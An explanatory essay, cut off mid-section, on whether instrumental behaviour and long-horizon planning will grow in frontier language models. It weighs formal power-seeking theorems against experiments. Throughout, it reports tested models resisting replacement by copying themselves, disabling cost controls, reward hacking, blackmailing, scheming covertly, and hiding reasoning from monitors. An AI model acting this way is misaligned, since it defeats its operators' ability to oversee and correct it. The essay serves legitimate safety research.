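# Will instrumental behaviour and long-horizon strategic planning keep growing in frontier language models?

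## What is being forecast and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The most capable ones are called frontier models. Companies now use them as agents, which carry out whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, while earlier systems answered single questions. Recent models can complete longer tasks than earlier ones. In some tests they have also deceived their operators, interfered with attempts to shut them down or taken resources without permission, because doing so helped with the task. The question is whether these two developments will continue as developers scale models up, and whether they will continue together.

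There are three competing views of how this kind of misbehaviour relates to capability. The first is that more capable models will misbehave more, because a model that plans better will more often identify staying in operation and holding resources as useful steps towards its goal. The second is that the rate of misbehaviour depends on what developers reward and penalise in training, so it can fall even as models become far more capable. The third is that capable models will mostly fail inconsistently, going wrong in a different way on each attempt, and will seldom work steadily towards a goal that nobody wanted.

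Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "keeps growing", which can refer to at least three quantities.

### How a language model becomes an agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these systems. In pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of text and other material while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

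A model can get a high score on an automatic check in a way the check's designers did not intend, for instance by editing the tests that its program was supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model with more room for this reasoning can break a hard problem into smaller ones.

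The last component is scaffolding, the software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. The scaffold gives the model its task and a list of the tools. The model writes its reasoning and then a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to write its next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the scaffold stops it. A task of several hours may take hundreds of turns, and an early mistake or bad idea can persist through all the later ones.

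### Goals, instrumental behaviour and scheming

Someone who wants to visit her sister abroad has a final goal, the visit, and instrumental goals that serve it, such as saving money and renewing her passport. Someone who wants to open a bakery has a different final goal but also needs money, and both people need to stay alive. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) traces the standard account to papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. The usual examples are self-preservation and acquiring resources.

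Instrumental behaviour is action taken because it helps reach some goal. Most of it is harmless, such as saving a backup before editing a file. The worry is about actions that go against instructions or oversight, and from here on the term mainly refers to those. A test task from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) illustrates their ordinary scale. An agent has to save the results of a machine-learning run before a cost-control system ends it. The approved route is to export the results and ask for an extension, but the agent can take a shortcut by disabling the cost control.

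An agent that takes the shortcut may have worked out that the control stood in its way, but it may also have misread the policy or copied a common pattern from its training data. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore apply their label to the type of action and make no claim about its cause. Most tests in this field have to do something similar, so researchers usually don't verify the "because" in the definition.

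Strategic planning means choosing steps for their effect on a later outcome and changing them when circumstances change. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a large experiment on this kind of behaviour at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The researchers varied whether forbidden behaviour would achieve anything, whether humans would review it and whether the model was under threat of replacement. They also varied details that should not matter to a strategist, such as the date of the scene. If a model's behaviour changes with the first group of factors, it begins to be fair to call that behaviour "strategic". The researchers acknowledge that sorting the factors into the two groups was a judgement call.

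*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what the people in charge intend. In-context scheming is the narrower case in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its prompt gave or suggested, against its operators' wishes. Some tests add a nudge, which is wording that urges the model to pursue the goal above all else. Scheming under a nudge shows what a model can do with a goal it was given, but provides little evidence about whether the model would form such a goal unaided.

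### Ability, inclination and occasion

Ability, which papers usually call "capability", is what a model can do when someone directs it to try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar definition from philosophy, that a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Inclination, usually called "propensity", is how often a model does the thing when nobody directs it to. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard example of the difference, a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains.

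Models have become more able to self-replicate without any visible change in their inclination to do so. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for tests in which a model must carry out steps towards copying itself to other computers. Success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute had no evidence of any model attempting self-replication spontaneously. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so they don't include the agents of 2026.

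The third quantity, occasion, is how often deployment offers a situation in which the behaviour would help. It gets less attention than the other two. An agent that runs a company's servers all night, under a budget and a deadline, may meet several controls worth disabling, while one that summarises documents rarely meets any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly divides the requirements for loss of control into sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that gives access and opportunity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a non-profit that tests AI models, sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, but uses "opportunity" to mean whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place. If the monitoring is good, an agent can have plenty of occasions and still have no opportunity in METR's sense.

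In the simplest case the three quantities multiply:

attempts = occasions × inclination

successful attempts = attempts × ability

Here ability means the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an occasion comes up once every hundred hours of agent work, and over one year agents receive four times as many tasks, each four times as long. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Year one | Year two |
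|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Average length of a task | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Occasions | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Inclination (attempts per occasion) | 5% | 1% |
| Attempts | 50 | 160 |
| Ability (successes per attempt) | 40% | 75% |
| Successful attempts | 20 | 120 |

Inclination has dropped to a fifth of what it was, but attempts have more than tripled and successful attempts have increased sixfold. Three observers could therefore report different trends, all accurately. A newspaper that counts incidents would report a worsening problem. A developer that counts attempts per task would report a slight improvement, from one in 2,000 to one in 2,500. A laboratory that tests the model on a fixed set of situations would report a large improvement.

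Multiplying these quantities simplifies real cases, because although they can change separately, they also affect one another. For example, people give longer jobs to more capable agents, which creates more occasions for this behaviour. Some occasions also put more pressure on a model than others. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through seven tasks and found the shortcut or a similar violation in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%. When they blocked the approved route, so that the task could succeed only through the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. A model's inclination to take shortcuts therefore depends on the situation, and the same model will show more of this behaviour in a deployment where approved routes are often blocked than in one where they usually work.

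### Four kinds of scale

"Scaling up", like "keeps growing", can mean several things. Developers can use more compute (the amount of calculation) in pretraining, which allows larger models and more data. They can use more compute for reinforcement learning, or more while the model is answering, which allows longer chains of thought. They can also train models on longer tasks, such as projects that last for hours instead of ten-minute exercises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A forecast based only on model size would therefore miss much of what developers are now doing.

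There is also little reason to expect all four to push inclination the same way. More reinforcement learning could teach a model to take shortcuts if the scorer misses them, or train them out if the scorer detects them.

This makes trends over releases hard to interpret. Suppose a company's new model takes forbidden shortcuts twice as often as its last one. Between the two releases, the company has probably changed all four kinds of scale, along with the safety training, the part of post-training meant to teach rules of conduct. The scaffold may have changed too, and that alone can have a large effect. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success on a set of software problems by almost 40% over the best minimally equipped model. The doubling is a real trend over releases, but it is weak evidence of an effect of scale, since any of the other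 changes might have caused it.

Later training can greatly change how often a model schemes. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) found that the released version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed without being nudged about half as often as an early snapshot did. Outsiders rarely get access to both an early and a released version of a model. When the developers of an open model publish saved copies from successive points in its training, outsiders can make a finer comparison.

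*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested sixteen copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in training, on the same 76 prompts. Another model judged whether each response contained reasoning in favour of things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share that did was 25% after supervised fine-tuning and 38% after a round of training on preferred and rejected answers. It reached 46% two hundred steps into reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. Every copy had seven billion weights, so model size cannot explain these changes. Stopping at step 200 would suggest that reinforcement learning increases instrumental behaviour, while comparing only the first and last copies would suggest the opposite.

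The peak is uncertain because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses near it. The later decline is easier to trust because it continues across several copies in a row. However, the data are written answers to prompts, not actions in a working environment.

Alparslan and colleagues also give preliminary figures of 36% after supervised fine-tuning and 22% at the end of training for the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. At each stage, that is eight more prompts out of 76 than for the smaller model. The difference could be an effect of size, but two models and eight prompts are very little evidence, and the models may have differed in other ways.

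### What would count as growth

The most useful single measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon at that rate succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Ability keeps growing if successive models have longer horizons, as they have in METR's series, on tasks hard enough that the best models still fail some of them. A model with a long horizon in software work may not be skilled at evading oversight, so the forecast also needs tests that direct models to try to evade it. That ability is growing if the success rate on the same tests rises.

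Inclination keeps growing if newer models take the forbidden action more often in a fixed set of situations, where nothing nudges them towards it and an honest alternative is available. These rates are often tiny, so Järviniemi and colleagues argue for comparing odds instead of percentage points. Moving from 1% to 5% and moving from 50% to 54% are both increases of four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second raises them by only about 17%. They are also more confident in their findings about individual models than in trends across models, for which good evidence is harder to get.

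A falling rate is also ambiguous, because evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, could lower the rate in the laboratory without changing it in deployment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and gave none a high rating for how well its findings carry over to real deployment.

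A separate measure, error-incoherence, tests the third view. It is the share of a model's error that varies between repeated attempts at the same task. For example, over twenty attempts, it is low if the model makes the same mistake every time and high if it makes twenty unrelated mistakes. If error-incoherence rises with capability on long tasks, that would support the third view. If it falls, that would fit a model that steadily pursues the wrong goal, but it would fit a persistent misunderstanding equally well.

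Occasion keeps growing if deployed agents meet more situations per month in which breaking a rule would help, whether because there are more agents, their tasks are longer, or people give them wider permissions. No laboratory test can measure this. The evidence is in the records of the companies that build and run the agents, and outsiders see little of it. METR obtained non-public information on how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use and monitor agents internally, under terms that let each company redact anything it chose or withdraw without a public announcement.

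## The view that instrumental behaviour grows with capability

The oldest of the three views predates large language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is turned off, so being turned off is very bad by its own standard of success, and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get more computing hardware, because hardware helps it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it harms in the process.

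The argument assumes that the robot pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro defended this assumption by arguing that inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. Economic competition and natural selection create pressure to fix such weaknesses, but only those that someone is currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own program could look for all of them. Omohundro expected such a machine to end up maximising expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. On this account, consistency grows with capability, the opposite of what the third view predicts.

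Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard form. He listed five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping that goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring more resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not care about human welfare. He also argued that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which intermediate steps would serve its goal, and so more likely to take them.

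Bostrom qualified his argument in ways that matter for present systems. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. If software can make exact copies of itself, the survival of any one copy may not matter much. An agent that cannot easily acquire resources, or turn them into something useful, may find them not worth pursuing. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to learn more itself. A language-model agent with a one-hour task, a fixed compute budget and a supervisor to consult falls under several of these exceptions, but fewer will apply as tasks lengthen and permissions widen.

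Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more specific about which systems the argument covers. They must have advanced capabilities, make plans and have "strategic awareness", which means they plan with a model of the world good enough to predict, about as accurately as a person could, the effects of gaining more computing power or resisting shutdown. Carlsmith notes that strategic awareness comes in degrees. He then argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans. In his last two steps, he argues that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. A forecast about instrumental behaviour in the next few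 models depends only on much milder versions of the earlier steps.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith argue informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an environment as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes at random. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

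They define the power of a state as the agent's ability, starting from there, to do well under a whole range of reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can instead settle in either of two states, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

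A small case shows the main idea of the proof. An agent can press a button that switches it off permanently, which leads to one outcome, or leave the button alone and choose among n − 1 other outcomes. Each outcome's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so ties do not occur. Every outcome has the same chance, 1/n, of being the best, so leaving the button alone is optimal with probability (n − 1)/n. That probability is 67% with three outcomes, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

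Turner and colleagues' argument holds even if the rewards are not drawn independently. Any three rewards, say 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to "off" and two other outcomes in six ways, two of which give the 5 to "off". In either of those two, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for another outcome produces an assignment that favours staying on. Assignments that favour switching off can therefore never be in the majority.

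The theorem generalises this swap. Suppose that two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and that the second set contains a copy of the first, meaning the same options under different labels. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states favour the second action as favour the first. This version applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Similar results hold for agents that discount the future, but only under symmetries that few environments satisfy.

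The argument applies to shutdown because these models usually represent it as a state with no exit. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can either die, which leads to a single final screen, or turn away and keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, including many unrelated to the game's score.

The optimal move can still lead to a position with less power. In the paper's example, one move leads to a position from which the agent can reach three end states, and the other leads to a position from which it can reach only two of them. The first position has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second move is better for two-thirds of reward functions, because going through the first position is usually a detour.

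Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They note that agents in most real tasks see only part of their environment, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function instead of picking one at random.

### The premises that bring in scale

Turner and colleagues assume an optimal policy, and their theorem has no term for scale, so it does not predict how instrumental behaviour changes with a model's size or amount of training.

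An appendix to their paper comes closer. It describes an agent that can go left, where two end states are easy to reach, or right, where there are three. But two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number, which an agent that learns by trial and error will in practice never find. If each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, going left is worth 2/3 on average to both this agent and one that knows the whole environment. Going right is worth 1/2 on average to the first and 3/4 to the second. Greater ability here changes which action gives the agent more power, so an observer who knew only that both agents seek power would predict the wrong move for one of them.

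The first view needs some premises about scale to get from the theorem to a forecast about language models. One is that scale makes models more goal-directed, so that they act more like agents with stable aims. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that gave language models many pairwise choices and found more coherent preferences in larger models. This gives the premise some support, although choices in a survey may not carry over to actions in the middle of a task. The theoretical case is weaker than Omohundro suggested. Bostrom pointed out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes throughout that agents maximise expected utility, but is sceptical of the argument that exploitation would make them do so.

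Another premise is that the agent has foresight. It has to notice that a cost control will end its run before the results are saved, and that disabling the control would prevent this. This is a small-scale example of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. This premise seems the easiest to grant, since planning any long task involves noticing such things.

The remaining premise is reliable execution. Greater capability could change an agent's behaviour through reliability alone, while its goal stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical agent can attempt a task directly and succeed with probability 0.5, or first take a ten-step detour, perhaps to get extra computing time or wider permissions, that raises the chance of success to 0.9. If any step of the detour fails, the task fails. If each step succeeds with probability r, the overall chance of success with the detour is 0.9 × r¹⁰. At r = 0.90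 this is 0.31, so an agent that cares only about the task attempts it directly. At r = 0.99 it is 0.81, so the same agent takes the detour. The detour becomes the better choice once r exceeds about 0.943.

| Reliability per step | Success with a ten-step detour | Longest detour that beats going direct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 5 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 11 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 58 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.89 | 587 steps |

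If an agent's error rate per step falls to a tenth, detours roughly ten times as long become worth taking. An observer who counted detours would see the number jump between two model generations and might conclude that the agent's goals had changed.

This calculation leaves out two things that count against the first view. The first is that more capable models also get better at the direct route. If direct success rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the ten-step detour is worth taking only above a reliability of 0.988, and once direct success reaches 0.9 it is never worth taking. The incentive to take the detour therefore remains only if people keep giving models tasks that are hard for them. They probably will, since people want more capable agents for longer and harder tasks.

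The agent may also care about something besides the task. Suppose the detour breaks a rule, and the agent counts breaking it as a loss of k, on a scale where finishing the task is worth 1. At a reliability of 0.99, the agent gains from the detour only if k is below about 0.31. With perfect execution the limit is 0.4, so an agent with k = 0.5 never takes this detour, however capable it becomes. Capability alone cannot produce behaviour that would lose the agent more than it could ever gain. Much of the disagreement between the first view and the second is about how large k will be after training, and whether it will stay that large in situations that training did not cover.

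### Whether agents pursue what would be useful

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic. It argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

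The best reply to Thorstad concedes that an agent may not rob a bank just because the money would be useful, but argues that it may still commit smaller offences. Thorstad says he may bend his own scruples from time to time. The forbidden shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested, such as disabling a cost control to save some results, are closer to bending a scruple than to robbing a bank. A forecast of such minor violations only requires that agents sometimes pursue what would be useful. Thorstad's objection seriously weakens the argument that this behaviour leads to catastrophe, but it weakens the forecast much less.

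Thorstad also asks where extreme goals would come from. People who hold the first view usually point to reward functions that poorly capture what designers want, and to goals that fit the training environment but go wrong elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that most such examples involve very simple systems, whereas a language model understands what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

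Thorstad's example is weak evidence about agents. Pierucci and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models chose blackmail and deception when these appeared useful, while acknowledging that they were violating policy. Evidently a model can state a rule correctly and still break it. Thorstad's example does make the crudest version of the worry, that a machine will follow its instructions disastrously literally, look less likely for language models than it did for the systems Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

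The philosopher Dmitri Gallow challenges the thesis on different grounds in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but denies that power is one of them. Gallow argues that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, then it is trivially useful and the thesis becomes uninteresting. Thorstad adds that Gallow finds a tendency to keep options open but doubts that this gives an agent a reason to disempower people. A world with fewer other agents offers fewer ways to interact with them, so disempowering humanity could close off options.

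Tarsney answers by defining power as access to a wider range of possible results, regardless of what the agent wants. He then shows that if one position improves on another in every direction, any expected-utility maximiser that is not indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a result it dislikes in order to reach the better position. Reliable execution makes such risks smaller, so the detour calculation applies more generally. Gallow's point that people are worth having around still stands, because it concerns which positions are better in every direction. For many goals, a world in which humans cooperate with the agent may well offer the wider range of possible results.

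### What counting goals can and cannot show

One of Thorstad's objections to the theorem replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave, and everything it does there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Alternatively, the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is only one state is little evidence that an agent will avoid it.

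He also doubts that one can infer much about an actual agent from what holds for most reshuffled versions of its reward function. An agent that values being off at 3 and nothing else above 2 will switch itself off, even though most reshuffled versions of its values would lead it to stay on. Those other versions matter only if training could easily have produced one of them, and developers do not choose among them at random.

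The natural repair is to count only the goals that training could have produced. Krakovna and Kramar did this for trained agents in a 2023 theorem that, according to Thorstad, builds on the model of Turner and colleagues. Training rules out many goals, but many others may fit everything that happened in training equally well. If the agent never faced shutdown in training, those remaining goals can place any value on shutdown, and the count again favours staying on. If training included many cases of accepting shutdown, the count no longer favours staying on unless the agent learned something narrower than its trainers intended. The repair therefore works best for situations unlike any in training. Tarsney's further reservation is that this whole family of theorems assumes an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards.

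His own framework avoids both that assumption and the counting of states. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events. Each position in the tree gives it access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, from a distribution that favours no outcome over another. He then proves two positive results:

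- If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose A than B, though not certain to.
- If A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction, a random agent will almost surely choose A.

A destroyed agent has access to only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers everything that destruction does and more. Dreamland is not a counterexample, because neither Dreamland nor the ordinary world includes the other's lotteries, and Tarsney's results don't predict which one an agent would choose.

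The framework's main weakness is that it applies to few real choices. Most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so one option's set of lotteries rarely contains another's. Tarsney tried relaxing the requirement so that A only has to contain a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and found that an agent may then be no more likely to choose A than B. In his example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Down offers more choice, but an agent will prefer to go up whenever it values the first outcome above the second, and a random agent does so half the time. Tarsney also proves that no convergent instrumental goal ranks every pair of options. He argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which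 an agent fixing a program under a budget does not have.

The survival result also relies on the idealisation that a surviving agent can still bring about the same outcome as shutdown by doing nothing. If it survived by refusing an instruction to shut down, however, it can no longer bring about the outcome in which it complied. This makes no difference to an agent whose goals concern only chess or paperclips. But if an agent aims even partly to do what its operators ask, resisting rules out an outcome it values. Neither option then includes all the outcomes available under the other, so the result again does not apply. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so this is the ordinary case for them.

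On balance, the formal work supports the claim that an agent that consistently pursues a goal that doesn't depend on its operators' wishes will usually have reasons to stay in operation and widen its options, and will act on more of those reasons as it becomes more competent. Whether language models are agents of that kind is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

### What the view predicts for the next models

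This view predicts that if developers increase capability while holding training in rules of conduct fixed, models will take forbidden steps more often in situations where those steps help. Developers change both at once, so comparing successive releases tests this only loosely. A better test would give a smaller and a larger pretrained model the same safety training, or vary how long one model reasons before acting, and compare rates of rule-breaking in the same situations. Apollo Research found that more capable models are better at in-context scheming, which fits this view, but the finding doesn't show what they do when the prompt gives them no goal.

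As models improve, they should also break rules more often where the approved route fails and less often where a violation achieves nothing. The results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are mixed. Violations rose when they blocked the approved route, as the detour calculation implies when direct success falls to zero. But an agent weighing a rule against a task should also break the rule more readily as the task becomes more important, and stressing the importance of success had little effect on violations. That counts somewhat against the view, unless the wording failed to change how much the models valued success.

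A more distinctive prediction is that as models become more reliable, they will begin to take forbidden routes of dozens of steps, where earlier models took only shortcuts of one or two. Because of the threshold in the calculation, a particular kind of violation could go from very rare to frequent within one generation. A fixed set of tests that offered only short shortcuts would miss these longer violations.

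In Bostrom's more troubling version of the same threshold, an agent might cooperate as long as cooperation served its goal, and stop once it expected to achieve more by other means. People who take this possibility seriously therefore get little reassurance from low rates of misbehaviour in current models, which also makes their view hard to refute. Pierucci and colleagues relay a systematic review that found no clear examples of full, intentional power-seeking, and they explain this by saying that systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any negative result about any model.

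The view would be hard to defend if violation rates kept falling over several generations of models while time horizons lengthened. This evidence would need to come from situations where breaking a rule gave a clear advantage and the models showed no sign of recognising a test. People who hold the view could still cite Omohundro's original qualification that the drives appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. But if developers can reliably counteract them, the first and second views lead to much the same forecast.

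## The view that training decides the inclination

In the detour calculation, whether an agent took a forbidden route depended partly on k, the loss it assigned to breaking a rule. People who hold the second view think developers set k in post-training and can raise it even as models become more capable.

One reason to believe this is that models able to do the same thing differ greatly in how often they do it unasked. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares how often agents deceive when a prompt tells them to and when they merely have an incentive. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived often when instructed but much less often with only an incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained highly deceptive without instruction. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the instructed prompt also included a deceptive role and worked examples.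 In a few open models, fine-tuning towards honesty significantly reduced uninstructed deception, but small-scale training that favoured a company's interests did not significantly increase it.

Gemini and DeepSeek also differ in pretraining data, size and much else, so the contrast between them can't show that post-training is responsible. Comparing versions of the same model is more informative.

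### Two versions of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic allowed Apollo Research to publish results for an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 alongside those for the released version. Apollo ran both through the same seven tasks. In one of them, the model learns that another system will replace it and has the means to copy files to the new server. Prompts with a strong nudge state a goal and add that nothing else matters. Prompts without the nudge state only the goal, except in one task, where they give no goal.

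The overall rate of scheming without a nudge halved because the rate fell on five tasks, although it rose on one. The released version showed no measurable scheming on four tasks. With a strong nudge, the rate fell on four tasks and rose on three, and the overall rate did not change significantly.

The nudged results are evidence that the released model could still find and carry out a scheming strategy, at least in these simple settings. The drop without a nudge therefore probably reflects a change in inclination, as the second view predicts. Apollo is cautious about using the nudged results to measure ability. A model that schemes in 70% of nudged runs may be no more able than one that schemes in 30%, because the whole difference could come from willingness.

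The same results show that the behaviour is easy to bring back. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to obey rules of conduct, and a prompt stating that nothing but the goal matters puts the two in conflict. An operator may write such a nudge unknowingly by telling an agent to finish a database migration by Monday no matter what.

Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained either version, so the comparison can't establish that safety training caused the difference. The released Opus 4 still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Across the companies Apollo tested, more capable models schemed more on average, with large differences between tasks. A supporter of the first view could argue that capability raised the rate and later training reversed part of the increase.

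### Training against the behaviour on purpose

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to scheme. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of the automated graders scoring its outputs during training. This preliminary finding suggests that the models partly learned when to expect their outputs to be checked.

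*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader attempt, which used AI agents to search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including power seeking, deception and reward hacking. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

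For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimising. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a developer who trains against a single test may improve the model's behaviour little outside that test.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 training examples brought its scores on the ten failures close to those of the released model. Lowering a known, measurable inclination therefore seems to take little training data. The evidence is limited to such inclinations, because these failures already had good public benchmarks. Most of the models in the study also had between two and seven billion weights, too few for anyone to give them a week-long project with access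 to a company's servers.

The main evidence from a frontier model is its developer's own account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To improve alignment, OpenAI changed several stages of training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol did.

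If that result holds up, it is the best example so far of the second view, although some outside tests of Astra conflict with it. OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the flags relied on reading chains of thought, some of the drop could have occurred because misbehaviour became harder to detect.

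### What one added instruction can change

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, asks whether models become harder to steer as they become more capable. The study uses InstrumentalEval, the set of 76 prompts behind the OLMo-3 results. He et al. (2025) published the set to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour, hacking computer systems, self-replication, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one, the model manages a three-person project, a team member falls ill on the first day, and the model has to write a progress report for a boss who may replace it.

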